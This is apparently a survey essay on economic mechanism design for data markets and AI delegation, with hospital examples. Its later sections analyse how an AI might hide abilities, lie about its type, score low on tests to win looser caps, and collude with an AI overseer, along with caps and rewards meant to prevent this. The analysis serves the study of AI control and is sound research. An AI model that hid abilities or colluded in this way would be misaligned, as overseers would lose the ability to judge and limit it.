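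Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, call this effect on other people a data externality. They measure leaked information by how much the data improve a platform's estimate of a person's characteristics. In their model, the price of a person's data is the value she puts on privacy multiplied by the extra leakage her own sale causes. This price falls as more people sell. If the data of two otherwise identical people have a correlation above about 0.85, the platform pays less in total for both people's data than it would for one person's alone.

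The result depends on what people expect. If each group expected the other to refuse, each would ask for 10, and the company would not pay 20. At any price between 2 and 10, selling and refusing are both equilibria. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets the equilibrium it prefers. This assumption may be too pessimistic if patients can organise.

The market does no harm if the people who most value their privacy have data unrelated to anyone else's, but even a weak relationship can cause harm. One of the paper's examples has two communities of ten people. Members of the first value their privacy at 0.9 times what the platform gains from the information, so on their own they should sell. If members of the second value theirs at three times the platform's gain, the paper's formula implies that a correlation of 0.08 between the communities makes the whole market worse than no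 market.

Disclosing one person's data can also benefit others, as when one driver's location warns other drivers about traffic. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) studies a company that buys data from consumers and sells them to a producer. Whether disclosure helps or harms others, the company pays each person only for the difference her own disclosure makes to her, which shrinks as the number of people grows. This may explain why people who say they value privacy give up their data for very little. A low price is therefore poor evidence that they do not care about privacy.

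Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. People may split up between platforms to limit what others reveal about them, and lose the benefits of being on the same platform. A separate tax on each person's data sale would work, but the government would need to know how much each person values privacy and whose data reveal what. A uniform tax could close a harmful market, but might also prevent useful sales.

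They prefer a trusted mediator that collects everyone's data and removes from the data for sale anything that would reveal information about those who refused to sell. In the example, each group could then keep its information completely secret by refusing, so each would ask for 10 and the company would not buy. Under this scheme, the total surplus is never negative and never lower than in the ordinary market. However, the mediator has to hold the records of the people who refused, some of whom may have done so because they didn't trust anyone with their records.

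### Dividing the reward among holders

If the three hospitals pool their records to train a sepsis model, someone has to decide how much each contribution was worth. Suppose a model trained on A's or B's records alone is worth 40, and one trained on C's alone is worth 20. A and B have similar patients, so a model trained on both their records is worth only 50. A model trained on C's records and either A's or B's is worth 70, and one trained on all three sets is worth 90.

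The Shapley value, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig used to divide a firm's output, pays each hospital its average contribution over the six orders in which the three could join. Each hospital comes first, second and last in two orders each. C adds 20 when it comes first, 30 when it comes second and 40 when it comes last, so its share is 30. A adds 40 when it comes first, 10 when it follows only B, 50 when it follows only C, and 20 when it comes last, so its share is also 30. B's share is the same. C's records are worth half as much as A's on their own, but they earn the same because they contain information the others lack.

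The calculation requires a separate model for every combination of holders, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional holder, as the number of bundles in an auction does with each additional item. A designer can estimate the shares from a random sample of the orders in which holders could be added, but each order still requires many training runs.

Copying is a more awkward problem. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar describe two sellers with identical data who each get half of the revenue. If one registers a copy as a third dataset, each dataset gets a third, so the copier gets two thirds. In the hospital example, A can raise its share from 30 to 33.3 by registering its records twice. B loses the most because its records overlap with A's.

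| Rule | A | B | C | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Shapley value, A registers a copy | 33.3 | 25 | 31.7 | 90 |
| Banzhaf value | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Banzhaf value, A registers a copy | 30 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 85 |

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar's remedy, which reduces a dataset's share according to its similarity to the others. The reduction also penalises a hospital that happens to have similar patients. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) recommends rules such as the Banzhaf value, which gives every combination of the other holders equal weight. A then gains nothing from one copy and loses from further copies. But B is still worse off, and the shares no longer add up to the value of the model, so the designer has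 to decide what to do with the remaining 5.

In the marketplace that Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar propose, buyers do not have to value individual datasets. A logistics company might offer $1,000 for each percentage point by which the data improve its demand forecasts. The marketplace trains a forecasting model on shops' counts of passers-by, charges the company for the improvement and divides the money among the shops. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar assume that the shops have already collected the data, have no concerns about privacy and cannot change the quality of what they sell, so they leave out several reasons why real holders might not cooperate.

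### Free riding in federated learning

Hospitals often cannot hand over patient records. In federated learning, each holder instead trains a shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. Every holder normally gets the finished model. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, show that this gives most holders no reason to collect data.

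In one version of their model, a sepsis model trained on *m* records might have an accuracy of 1 − 2√(10/*m*). Suppose each record costs a hospital the equivalent of 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. A hospital working alone collects 1,000 records, because one more would add less than it cost. Its model is 80% accurate and its records cost the equivalent of 10 points, so its net benefit is 70 points.

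Now the hospitals share the model, and A can collect records slightly more cheaply than B and C. A still collects about 1,000. Once the model has those records, another is not worth its cost to B or C, so they collect none. The total is the same as if A had worked alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with any number of holders, only the one with the lowest cost contributes. If the problem is too expensive for any holder to tackle alone, nobody contributes.

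Their solution, accuracy shaping, adjusts the model each hospital receives to what it contributed:

1. Up to the amount it would have collected alone, the hospital gets only a model trained on its own records.
2. For each record beyond that, the accuracy of its model rises by slightly more than the record costs.
3. The increase continues until the hospital reaches the accuracy of the model trained on everyone's records.

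If the three hospitals have equal costs, each now collects about 2,230 records, and the shared model is 92% accurate. The scheme involves no payments. Each hospital's benefit, net of its collection costs, is 70, the same as if it had worked alone. The whole gain goes to the patients, through the model's higher accuracy. If only the hospitals' own benefits counted, the best total would be about 2,080 records, rather than the nearly 6,700 they collect. Accuracy shaping therefore suits a designer who values accuracy for the sake of people outside the scheme.

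In equilibrium, no hospital receives the worse model, but the threat has to be believable. If hospital C collected too little data, a designer with a 92% accurate sepsis model might still be unwilling to give C's patients an 80% accurate one.

The scheme also requires the designer to know what each record costs, or to pay an information rent to find out. It treats all records as interchangeable, which would be wrong if C's elderly patients were the ones the model kept misjudging. It also includes no way to check that the records are real.

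### Paying for data that might be invented

A designer with trustworthy test data can reward data holders by how well a model trained on their data performs on the test data. But if the test data are biased, holders earn more by biasing their data in the same direction. *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction* (Chen, Shen and Zheng, 2020) applies the idea behind peer prediction to whole datasets, scoring each one against the others instead of using test data.

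Let θ be the fact that the designer wants to learn. The score for two datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ is

log Σ *p*(θ|*D*₁) *p*(θ|*D*₂) / *p*(θ),

where the sum covers every possible value of θ. The score is high when both datasets make the same values more likely than they seemed before. Its average equals the mutual information between the datasets, meaning how much one tells about the other. Tampering with a dataset cannot increase this, so if the others are honest, a holder does best to be honest too.

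Suppose there is a 50% chance that the triage system has the fault, and A and B each have records that point to the right answer 80% of the time. If their records agree, the score is log 1.36, or 0.31. If they conflict, it is log 0.64, or −0.45. To avoid charging anyone, the designer rescales the scores so that the lowest pays nothing and the highest pays $1,000.

| What A submits | Average payment to A |
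|---|---|
| Its real records | $680 |
| Invented records that point neither way | $592 |
| Records altered to point the other way | $320 |

The scheme strongly discourages A from reversing its evidence, but A earns only $88 more for real records than for invented ones. If real records cost more than $88 to collect, A makes more money by inventing them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that someone with no data can make money this way, and can make more by using several accounts. Their proofs assume that the designer can verify identities. If the designer didn't rescale the scores, invented records that pointed neither way would earn nothing, but honest data holders would sometimes have to pay.

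A holder can also alter its data without penalty if the designer would still draw the same conclusion about θ, so honesty is only weakly best. Whether a change is detectable depends on the statistical model. In one common case, where the designer estimates an average from data with a known spread, the scheme penalises copying and withholding but may miss other changes.

C's records earned a large Shapley share because they contained information that A's and B's lacked. Peer scoring, by contrast, gives no reward for information that does not show up in anyone else's data, because the designer cannot distinguish it from fabrication. A designer who wants unusual data therefore needs an independent check, such as auditing a random sample of records.

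### Modules that an owner can withdraw

Payment determines only whether a holder contributes data. After ordinary training, a developer cannot easily remove one contributor's influence from the model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model from the Allen Institute for AI that keeps each owner's contribution in a separate module.

FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a type of model in which each layer contains several alternative modules, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. The owners build it as follows:

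1. The developer trains a public model with 7 billion parameters on public text and gives every owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a second expert and trains it on private data, while the public expert and the layers that all experts share stay fixed. Experts from different owners can later work together because each has learned to work with the same public one.
3. The owner also trains a routing vector, which starts as the average of numerical summaries of its documents. The router uses it to recognise text that suits the expert.
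4. The developer puts the experts and their vectors together, without seeing the data.

Shi and colleagues tested this with public text and seven other collections, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts, which stood in for private data. The average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for FlexOlmo, while the best earlier way of combining separately trained models scored 47.6. In a smaller test with four collections, FlexOlmo scored lower (47.8) than a model trained on all the data together (51.5), which used about twice the computing power. A joint model trained with the same computing power as FlexOlmo, and so on only half the data, scored 46.3.

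An owner can withdraw by having the developer delete its expert and routing vector. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. Since no other part of the model learned from the news collection, deletion removes its influence completely. *Unlearning*, which tries to erase data from an ordinary model after training, is less reliable. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), which tests another modular design, finds that abilities removed by unlearning can be recovered, whereas removing a module works almost as well as never training on the data.

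The guarantee has an exception. The developer raised the score from 51.3 to 52.4 by adjusting all the routing vectors together, using public documents that resembled each private collection. A program trained on the private data had chosen those documents, so traces of a withdrawn collection may remain in the other owners' vectors.

Deletion also applies only to copies the developer controls. Anyone who downloaded the module can keep using it, and may be able to extract some of the data. Shi and colleagues gave models the opening words of 10,000 mathematics documents and had them try to complete each one ten times. FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, and a separate model trained on the mathematics collection reproduced 1.6%. A model that wasn't trained on the documents reproduced 0.1%, presumably because some text is predictable. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues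 recommend differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect the result. Hospitals would probably need it, since reproducing even 0.7% of 100,000 patient records would expose 700 of them.

*MetaMoE* (2026) points out that the routing vector also discloses the average of the private documents' numerical summaries, and proposes mixing in public documents to hide it. Withdrawal does not undo a data externality. If C removes its module, A's module may still reveal much about C's patients.

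Separate modules could help with the earlier problems, however. A developer can switch experts on and off without retraining, so it could calculate the Shapley shares of seven owners by testing all 128 combinations of their experts in one model. It could also give low contributors a version with fewer experts, as accuracy shaping requires. But nobody else sees an owner's private data, so an owner could still submit a module trained on invented records. Small owners may also struggle to afford to train a full-sized expert, so *FlexMoRE* (2026) allows much smaller ones.

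### Licences and pay-per-crawl in 2026

Much of the data that AI companies want is already on public websites, whose owners can control access mainly by blocking crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites in July 2025. It also launched Pay Per Crawl, which lets a site charge a crawler for each page it collects. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) describes the process: the site sets a price, the crawler accepts it as part of its request, and Cloudflare handles the payment. By June 2026, sites could vary the price by request and leave some pages free, according to Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026).

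A month later, Cloudflare began to turn the scheme into Pay Per Use. Conroy explains in *Making AI search smarter*, a post on the company's blog, that an AI system may cite a page in thousands of answers after a crawler collects it once, or never use a page that a crawler collects repeatedly. In one trial, the search company Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their content appears in its results. In another, agents using You.com buy individual items as they need them. Conroy calls the project an experiment.

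A separate standard, Really Simple Licensing (RSL), lets publishers state terms that crawlers can read. The terms can require attribution or payment, either per crawl or each time a model uses the content. The RSL Collective (2025) released version 1.0 in December with the support of more than 1,500 organisations. RSL builds on robots.txt, a file in which sites list the pages that crawlers should avoid. Crawlers can ignore such a file unless something else blocks them.

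Individual contracts remain more common than automatic payments. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, most negotiated case by case. They write for Cloudflare, which profits from this market, but concede that "content valuation is still unresolved" and that licensing is unlikely to replace the income publishers have lost.

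These schemes mainly help owners withhold content until someone pays, and even that only partly works. Google uses the same crawler for search and AI and supplies about 88% of sites' referral visits, so few publishers can risk blocking it. RSL lets a publisher permit search while reserving other uses, but this works only if Google respects the distinction.

Even a publisher that can block every crawler faces the patient groups' problem, because refusing to sell protects little if another site sells the same facts cheaply. Pay Per Use comes closer than Pay Per Crawl to rewarding a page's contribution, but a site that rewrites someone else's article could collect part of the reward, much as A did by registering its records twice. Ceramic.ai's publishers can also see which queries lead to their pages. This helps honest writers learn what readers need, but it could also help others mass-produce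 pages to match. Blocking a crawler later does not remove a publisher's articles from models already trained on them.

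## When the AI has private aims and abilities

The hospitals' shared triage system may also have private information. It may have abilities that no one has seen it use, and it may favour decisions that the hospitals would not make. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the same problem arises inside teams of AI agents, where a supervising agent assigns subtasks to specialised agents that know more about their own work than it does and may have their own goals. The theory of Bergemann and colleagues covers both cases.

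### Honesty and obedience

In this theory, the designer announces the rules in advance. The AI reports a type, meaning its possible actions, preferences, beliefs and information. It then receives a recommended plan, observes something about the situation and acts. A report can be anything the designer learns before deciding what the AI may do, such as a test score or the record of a trial period. The AI need not understand the rules, because if developers repeatedly retrain systems with certain scores and keep the others, the surviving systems may behave as if they had chosen their scores.

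Even after an honest report, the designer depends on the AI to act, whereas an auctioneer with honest bids can hand over the goods herself. The rules must therefore make both honesty and obedience the AI's best choice, and they must deter lying and disobeying together as well as separately. Suppose the triage system can transfer patients but reports that it can only rank them. The rules for a ranking system may include no penalty for transfers, because such a system could not make any. The triage system might then gain by lying and disobeying together, even if it would lose by doing either alone. Bergemann and colleagues call this a double deviation. The designer can prevent this one by forbidding, after each report, every action that the recommended plan never uses.

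An AI can hide an ability but cannot fake one, so the theory specifies the types that each type of AI can claim to be. If type X can pose as Y, and Y can pose as Z, then X must also be able to pose as Z.

With this condition, the revelation principle still holds. The designer again looks up what the reported type would have done under the old rules and recommends that plan to the AI. If Y used to pose as Z, then X can now get Z's treatment by claiming to be Y. The old equilibrium rules out a gain from this only if X could already have posed as Z, which the condition guarantees.

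### Which behaviour rewards can support

A designer who could measure both the AI's action and the situation exactly could set a separate reward for every combination and obtain anything the AI is able to do. Usually the designer sees only the action. Suppose the designer wants the triage system to run in slow mode on quiet nights and in fast mode on busy ones, but only the system knows which kind of night it is. The system always prefers fast mode, by 1 point on quiet nights and 3 on busy ones. A reward of 2 for slow mode produces the right choice every night. But if the preference is 3 points on quiet nights and 1 on busy ones, no reward works, because it would have to be at least 3 to get slow mode on quiet nights and at most 1 to keep fast mode on busy ones.

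A test called cyclical monotonicity detects such cases. It moves each recommended action to the next situation in a loop and adds up the AI's gains and losses. If the AI gains in total, no reward can support the plan, because every action still occurs once and the rewards cancel. In the example, swapping the two modes changes the AI's total by 1 − 3 = −2 in the workable case and by 3 − 1 = 2 in the other.

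Bergemann and colleagues nest one such test inside another. The inner test takes the report as given and loops through situations. The outer test loops through types and checks whether they would gain in total if each made the next one's report and then acted as suited it best, which covers double deviations. It counts only lies that a type is able to tell. If rewards depend only on reports and actions, a plan is achievable exactly when it passes both tests. A computer can check a given plan quickly, but finding the best plan is much harder.

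If types differ in ability and only the stronger can pose as the weaker, the outer test is easy to pass because the possible lies never form a loop. The designer can give the stronger AI a bonus for revealing its strength, and the weaker AI cannot claim it. In practice, though, designers often control only what an AI may do and cannot offer such a bonus.

### Caps on what an AI may do

Suppose the triage system decides how many staff to call in each night. On its scale, 0 is right for the quietest night and 1 for the busiest, and every number in between is equally likely to be right. The system knows the right number, θ, but prefers θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The hospitals' loss is the square of the difference between θ and the number called in. The designer does not see θ but can set a cap. The system then chooses θ + *b*, the cap or the limit of its ability, whichever is lowest.

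A higher cap lets the AI respond to busy nights but leaves more room for overstaffing. For a cap *a* that is no lower than *b*, the average loss is

*ab*² + (1 − *a*)³/3 − 2*b*³/3.

For a bias of up to 0.5, this is lowest when *a* = 1 − *b*.

Suppose there are two equally likely types of AI. The weaker AI can call in at most 0.6 and has a bias of 0.1. The stronger AI can call in up to 1 and has a bias of 0.5. The ideal caps are 0.6 for the weaker AI, which cannot go higher anyway, and 0.5 for the stronger AI. But with those caps, the stronger AI would pose as the weaker one to get the higher cap, so the designer does best to give both a cap of 0.6.

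| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Caps of 0.6 and 0.5, if the designer knew the type | 0.055 |
| Cap of 0.6 for both | 0.057 |
| Cap of 0.5 for both | 0.065 |
| No AI, always call in 0.5 | 0.083 |
| No cap | 0.097 |

If the biases are reversed, the ideal caps are 0.5 for the weaker AI and 0.9 for the stronger. These caps are safe to offer because the stronger AI has no reason to pose as the weaker, and the weaker AI would prefer the 0.9 cap but cannot pass the test for it.

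In general, a set of caps keeps the AI honest only if the cap never falls as demonstrated ability rises. Bergemann and colleagues prove that testing is as good as knowing the AI's type if bias falls with ability, but no better than a single cap for all systems if bias rises with ability. If systems of middling ability are the most biased, the designer should give a range of them the same cap and allow more freedom only to systems that prove they are stronger.

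As Bergemann and colleagues note, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all tie deployment to tested abilities and require stronger safeguards above certain thresholds. If a higher score leads to less freedom for the AI, such a rule rewards it for scoring low. Yet the case for restricting more capable systems is strongest when they are also more dangerous. Safeguards that do not limit what the AI may do, such as better protection against theft of the model, avoid this conflict.

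A bonus could also help. In the first example, the stronger AI's own average loss is 0.243 under a cap of 0.6 and 0.333 under a cap of 0.5. A bonus worth 0.09 to the AI would offset this difference and make it willing to reveal its ability and accept the lower cap, but the designer must be able to offer something the AI values besides freedom to act.

### When an AI can claim any aim

Tests can prove ability, but the theory has no comparable proof of good aims. If both types have full ability, each can claim either bias. Bergemann and colleagues show that, if the possible biases are not too large, no menu of permissions then beats a single cap of

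1 − √(average squared bias).

For biases of 0.1 and 0.5, this cap is about 0.64.

The cap also affects which training method a developer should prefer. Suppose one method always produces a bias of 0.35, while another produces 0.2 or 0.5 with equal probability. Without a cap, the predictable method is better because its expected loss is 0.123, compared with 0.145 for the other. With the best cap for each, the losses are 0.065 and 0.064, so the unpredictable method is slightly better. This is because the cap limits the loss when the bias is 0.5 but leaves the AI most of its freedom when the bias is 0.2.

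Bergemann and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean how little the possible biases vary. The example shows that more interpretability in this sense can do harm. The word more commonly refers to inspecting a particular model, which can only help here. If an inspection revealed which of the two biases the second method had produced, the designer could set the cap at 0.8 or 0.5 to match, and the average loss would fall to 0.056.

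### Two agents with linked biases

A designer who doesn't know the agents' biases may still know how they are related. Suppose two AI agents each choose the staffing for one hospital. Both know θ, and the designer wants both to choose it. The designer knows only that their biases are equal and opposite. It charges each agent 4.5 times the square of the difference between their choices. If the biases are 0.2 and −0.2, the agents choose θ + 0.02 and θ − 0.02, and their combined loss falls from 0.08 to 0.0008. A large enough charge brings both choices as close to θ as the designer wants.

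Bergemann and colleagues extend this to any known curve along which one agent's bias rises as the other's falls, as long as the curve includes the case where neither is biased. Simply penalising disagreement could then lead the agents to agree on the wrong number, so the rewards are more complicated. The size of the disagreement reveals both biases, and the rewards correct for them.

The designer has to be right about how the agents' biases are linked. If the biases are actually 0.2 and −0.1, the simple charge leads the agents to choose θ + 0.065 and θ + 0.035, and raising it only moves both choices towards θ + 0.05. If both biases are 0.2, the agents agree on θ + 0.2 and are never charged. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that biases may vary independently in practice, and leave open how to couple rewards in that case.

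### How much power to give an overseer

A designer might use a weaker but more trusted AI to oversee a stronger one. In the model, the overseer does not know θ and cannot do the staffing itself, but it can see the stronger AI's bias. It also has a bias of its own. The designer can give it one of three powers:

- **Approve:** let the stronger AI choose freely, or impose a fixed staffing level of 0.5.
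- **Limit:** decide which staffing levels the stronger AI may choose.
- **Reward:** attach any reward it likes to each staffing level.

Suppose the overseer would like 0.1 too many staff. The hospitals' losses are then as follows.

| Overseer's power | Stronger AI is unbiased | Stronger AI has a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 0.090 |
| Limit | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |

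An overseer that can set rewards makes the stronger AI choose θ + 0.1 every time. This is much better than what an AI with a bias of 0.3 would otherwise choose, but worse than what an unbiased one would. Setting limits also makes an unbiased AI's choices worse, though less so, because the overseer would make it call in at least 0.2 every night. Approval is therefore best for the hospitals if the chance that the AI is biased is below about 9%, limits are best between 9% and 12%, and rewards are best above that.

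The designer can also limit which rewards the overseer can choose. Bergemann and colleagues construct a list with one reward schedule for each possible bias of the stronger AI, designed to cancel that bias exactly. Every schedule also includes tempting rewards for two extreme staffing levels, such as 1.6 and −0.6, which the stronger AI will choose only if the schedule does not match its bias.

Suppose the overseer understates the bias by 0.1 to get the extra staff it wants. It succeeds on nine nights out of ten, but on the busiest tenth the stronger AI calls in 1.6. The overseer's average loss rises from 0.010 to 0.030, so it does better by reporting the bias honestly. The designer only needs to know an upper limit on the overseer's bias.

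However, this solution is fragile. If the overseer mistakenly understates the bias by 0.02, the stronger AI will choose the extreme level on 2% of nights. The hospitals' average loss is then about 0.008, nearly as high as if the overseer had been free to set any reward.

The overseer in this model also sees the bias at no cost. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), an auditor pays for each check and earns a reward for each misaligned answer it catches. If checks are always accurate, each check costs 1 and each catch earns 10, the auditor gains from checking only when more than a tenth of the answers are misaligned. The auditor therefore has little reason to keep checking a system that behaves well.

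### Delegating without a prior

These results depend on the probabilities that the designer assigns to the AI's possible aims. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) does not use such probabilities. In its model, the AI wants either exactly what the designer wants or exactly the opposite, and the designer uses a weighted average of the worst and best cases. The designer fixes how many people the AI selects for a treatment and limits what the AI knows about them, without asking the AI for a report.

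Suppose a treatment helps 4/9 of a group of patients and harms the rest. Each patient helped counts as +1 and each patient harmed as −1. The designer gives the AI data that may identify exactly who would benefit, and has it treat 4/9 of the group. The outcome is then 4/9 if the AI is aligned and −4/9 if it is hostile. If the worst case has a weight of 5/8, the weighted average is −1/9, so treating nobody would be better. Treating a different number does not help, because with such data any change that improves the best case worsens the worst case by at least as much.

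Limiting the data helps. Suppose the designer provides only data that leave every patient with at least a 1/3 chance of benefiting, and has the AI treat 1/6 of the group. In the best case, everyone it treats benefits, for a gain of 1/6. In the worst case, a third of them benefit, so the loss is 1/18. The weighted result is 1/36, which is better than treating nobody. The data should therefore be able to reveal clear benefit but not clear harm when most patients in the group would be harmed, and the reverse when most would benefit.

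Fudenberg and Liang also prove that an AI is most worth using when the decision would be close without it. In their example, the treatment helps 4/9 of one age group, 7/10 of another and 1/10 of a third. By their formulas, the designer should use the AI for all three groups if the weight on the worst case is below about 0.56. As the weight rises, the designer should stop using the AI for the 1/10 group first, then for the 7/10 group at about 0.71, and for the 4/9 group at 0.9.

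This approach protects a designer who has badly misjudged the AI's aims, but it treats a slightly biased AI as a possible enemy. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work. In the staffing example, even letting the AI choose without a cap beats fixing the level at 0.5 if the AI's bias is below about 0.29. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly finds that handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment, but that handing over particular kinds of decisions can make sense with moderate misalignment if the AI knows more or can do more.

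The designer in *Friend or Foe* also has to know how much the data could reveal. This is hard to know for medical images or doctors' notes, because an AI may find patterns in them that nobody else has noticed.

### Are AI preferences real enough?

Bergemann and colleagues require only that an AI's choices be coherent, and some philosophers set a similar standard for having desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the view that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact. This condition is meant to exclude thermometers. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats whether AI systems have such stable states as a largely empirical question.

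Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. The models had strong and often similar preferences. For example, they preferred explaining concepts to recommending products, and they chose shorter versions more often when a task was tedious than when it was creative. More capable models were less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring one question to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

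Some models, however, strongly favoured an option because of its position. When these models were excluded, capability was still fairly strongly linked to consistency for questions (a correlation of −0.60 with circular choices), but only weakly for professional tasks (−0.25). *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between earlier and later rewards. For delays of one to five years, several model families often changed their answer when the options were reordered.

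A model's preferences can also change with context. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models as they did different tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. When the models compared countries, the smallest model was the least sensitive to context and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive. A capable model may therefore have consistent preferences within one context but different preferences in another.

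Bergemann and colleagues treat preferences as shorthand for coherent choices, and give two further reasons for assuming that AI systems have preferences. First, training reinforces some behaviour, and one can literally call whatever it reinforces a preference. Second, competition should push AI systems towards coherence, since others could exploit an agent with incoherent preferences. Bergemann and colleagues accept that preferences may depend on the prompt, but say readers can apply their results to one prompt at a time.

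That last reply works for a system that always operates under the same instructions. But a deployment rule uses a report from one context to control actions in another. If the AI's preferences change between the two contexts, even an honest report describes the wrong type.

The AI must also respond to rewards as the theory predicts. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to make them work harder and found no reliable effect. In training, a reward changes what a model tends to do, while the theory adds the reward to preferences that stay the same. The theory therefore describes a worker offered a bonus better than a model in training. Enforced limits avoid this problem because they work whatever the AI wants. The theory represents a ban as an infinitely negative reward, which is accurate only if the designer can block the action.

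### Wrong beliefs, repeated decisions and collusion

If the designer's prior is wrong, a control mechanism can do worse than using no AI. Suppose the designer believes that the stronger AI is less biased, and offers caps of 0.5 and 0.9. If the stronger AI is actually more biased, it will prove its ability and take the cap of 0.9. The average loss is then 0.094, compared with 0.057 for a common cap of 0.6 and 0.083 for using no AI. Bergemann and colleagues hope that future work will produce mechanisms that depend less on what the designer believes about an AI's abilities and information.

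The theory is also static, whereas an AI agent may take thousands of actions in a row. Bergemann and colleagues reply that a whole sequence can count as one action, though finding the best rules would then be harder. They think a more fundamental problem is that the designer may change the rules after seeing what the AI does. On Knowledge Problem, Kiesling objects that the designer's beliefs are fixed and nobody in the model can revise the rules. But a designer who is free to revise the rules may be unable to keep a promise. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* shows that when the designer cannot commit in advance to how it will use a test, testing helps only if the AI's memory is imperfect.

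Two of the constructions avoid the problem of several equilibria, because coupled rewards have only one equilibrium and the restricted list of reward schedules gives the overseer only one best choice. Both results assume that the agents act separately. If the overseer shared the stronger AI's bias of 0.3, all three of its powers would lead to a loss of 0.09, which is worse than using no AI. The restricted list would still work if the designer had allowed for that much bias in the overseer. It would fail if the overseer also received a large enough share of the stronger AI's rewards, because the two would then jointly gain from choosing the wrong schedule.

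## Several masters and a designer who must be bound

The methods described so far assume one designer who sets the rules and keeps to them. In practice, each hospital may instruct the triage system separately, and the company that runs the system may break its promises.

Economists call it common agency when several parties (the principals) separately try to influence one party that acts on their behalf (the agent). AI systems increasingly work this way, but their interfaces are not built for it. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that the interfaces it evaluates put several people's messages, labelled by sender, into a single user role, although those people may want conflicting things.

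### Rival rewards for one system

Suppose hospitals A and B each gain 30 points if the system finds a dangerous error in their shared records. The system chooses the probability *p* of finding it, and the effort this takes lowers its own payoff by 50*p*² points. The hospitals see only whether it succeeds, so they can reward success but not effort, and they cannot fine it. If their rewards add up to *y* points, the system does best by setting *p* to *y*/100.

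If the hospitals act together, they offer 30 in total. The system then succeeds 30% of the time, and they gain 0.3 × (60 − 30) = 9. If they act separately, each offers 10, the system succeeds 20% of the time, and their total gain is 8. Neither wants to offer more, because it would pay the full increase while the other hospital got half the benefit.

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) gives the general theory. Each principal can cancel the others' offers and substitute the total it prefers, so in equilibrium the total reward is always the cheapest one that produces the agent's action. But that action is often the wrong one. Separate offers work as well as joint ones if principals acting together could get the ideal action at the ideal cost. Otherwise, rivalry generally adds a further loss. In the example, the error matters enough to justify a 60% chance of success, but the hospitals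 would settle for 30% even if they acted together, and rivalry lowers this to 20%.

The hospitals could remedy this by first agreeing on one set of instructions. Bernheim and Whinston point out that shareholders who disagree about a company's aims still set its managers' pay collectively, so the ordinary theory with one principal applies to them.

### Why the revelation principle fails

With several principals, asking the agent for its type is no longer enough. *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games* (Martimort and Stole, 2001) shows this with an example in which the agent has no private type. In a hospital version, hospitals A and B each decide what the system may do on their behalf about spare staff. It can share them, claim them first, or challenge the other hospital's claim. The table gives A's gain, B's gain and the system's own score.

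| | For B: claim | For B: share | For B: challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| For A: claim | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | −1, 5, 10 |
| For A: share | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| For A: challenge | 5, −1, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose each hospital lets the system choose between sharing and challenging. The system shares for both, and each hospital gains 1. If B switches to claiming, the system challenges on A's behalf, because that raises its score to 10, and B loses 1. The option to challenge deters B from claiming, so the system never needs to use it.

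When we apply the revelation principle, each hospital must fix a single action in advance, because the system has no type to report. If A fixes "share", B gains 2 by claiming. The only stable pair of fixed actions is for both to challenge, which gives everyone 0.

The proof of the revelation principle fails at the step where the designer looks up the message each type would send. With one principal, that message depends only on the type, but here it also depends on what the other hospital has offered. *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (2023) adds that the agent knows what it has told the other principals and what they have done. Hospital A could ask the system to report hospital B's offer too, but B's offer may depend on what the system says about A's offer, and so on without end. One hospital may also reward the system for lying to the other.

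Menus solve part of this problem. Each principal lists the outcomes it will accept and lets the agent choose. The agent's choice then reflects both its type and the rival offers, so no principal has to ask about either. Peters (1999), in *Common Agency and the Revelation Principle*, and Martimort and Stole show that menus can reproduce any equilibrium of a more complicated scheme.

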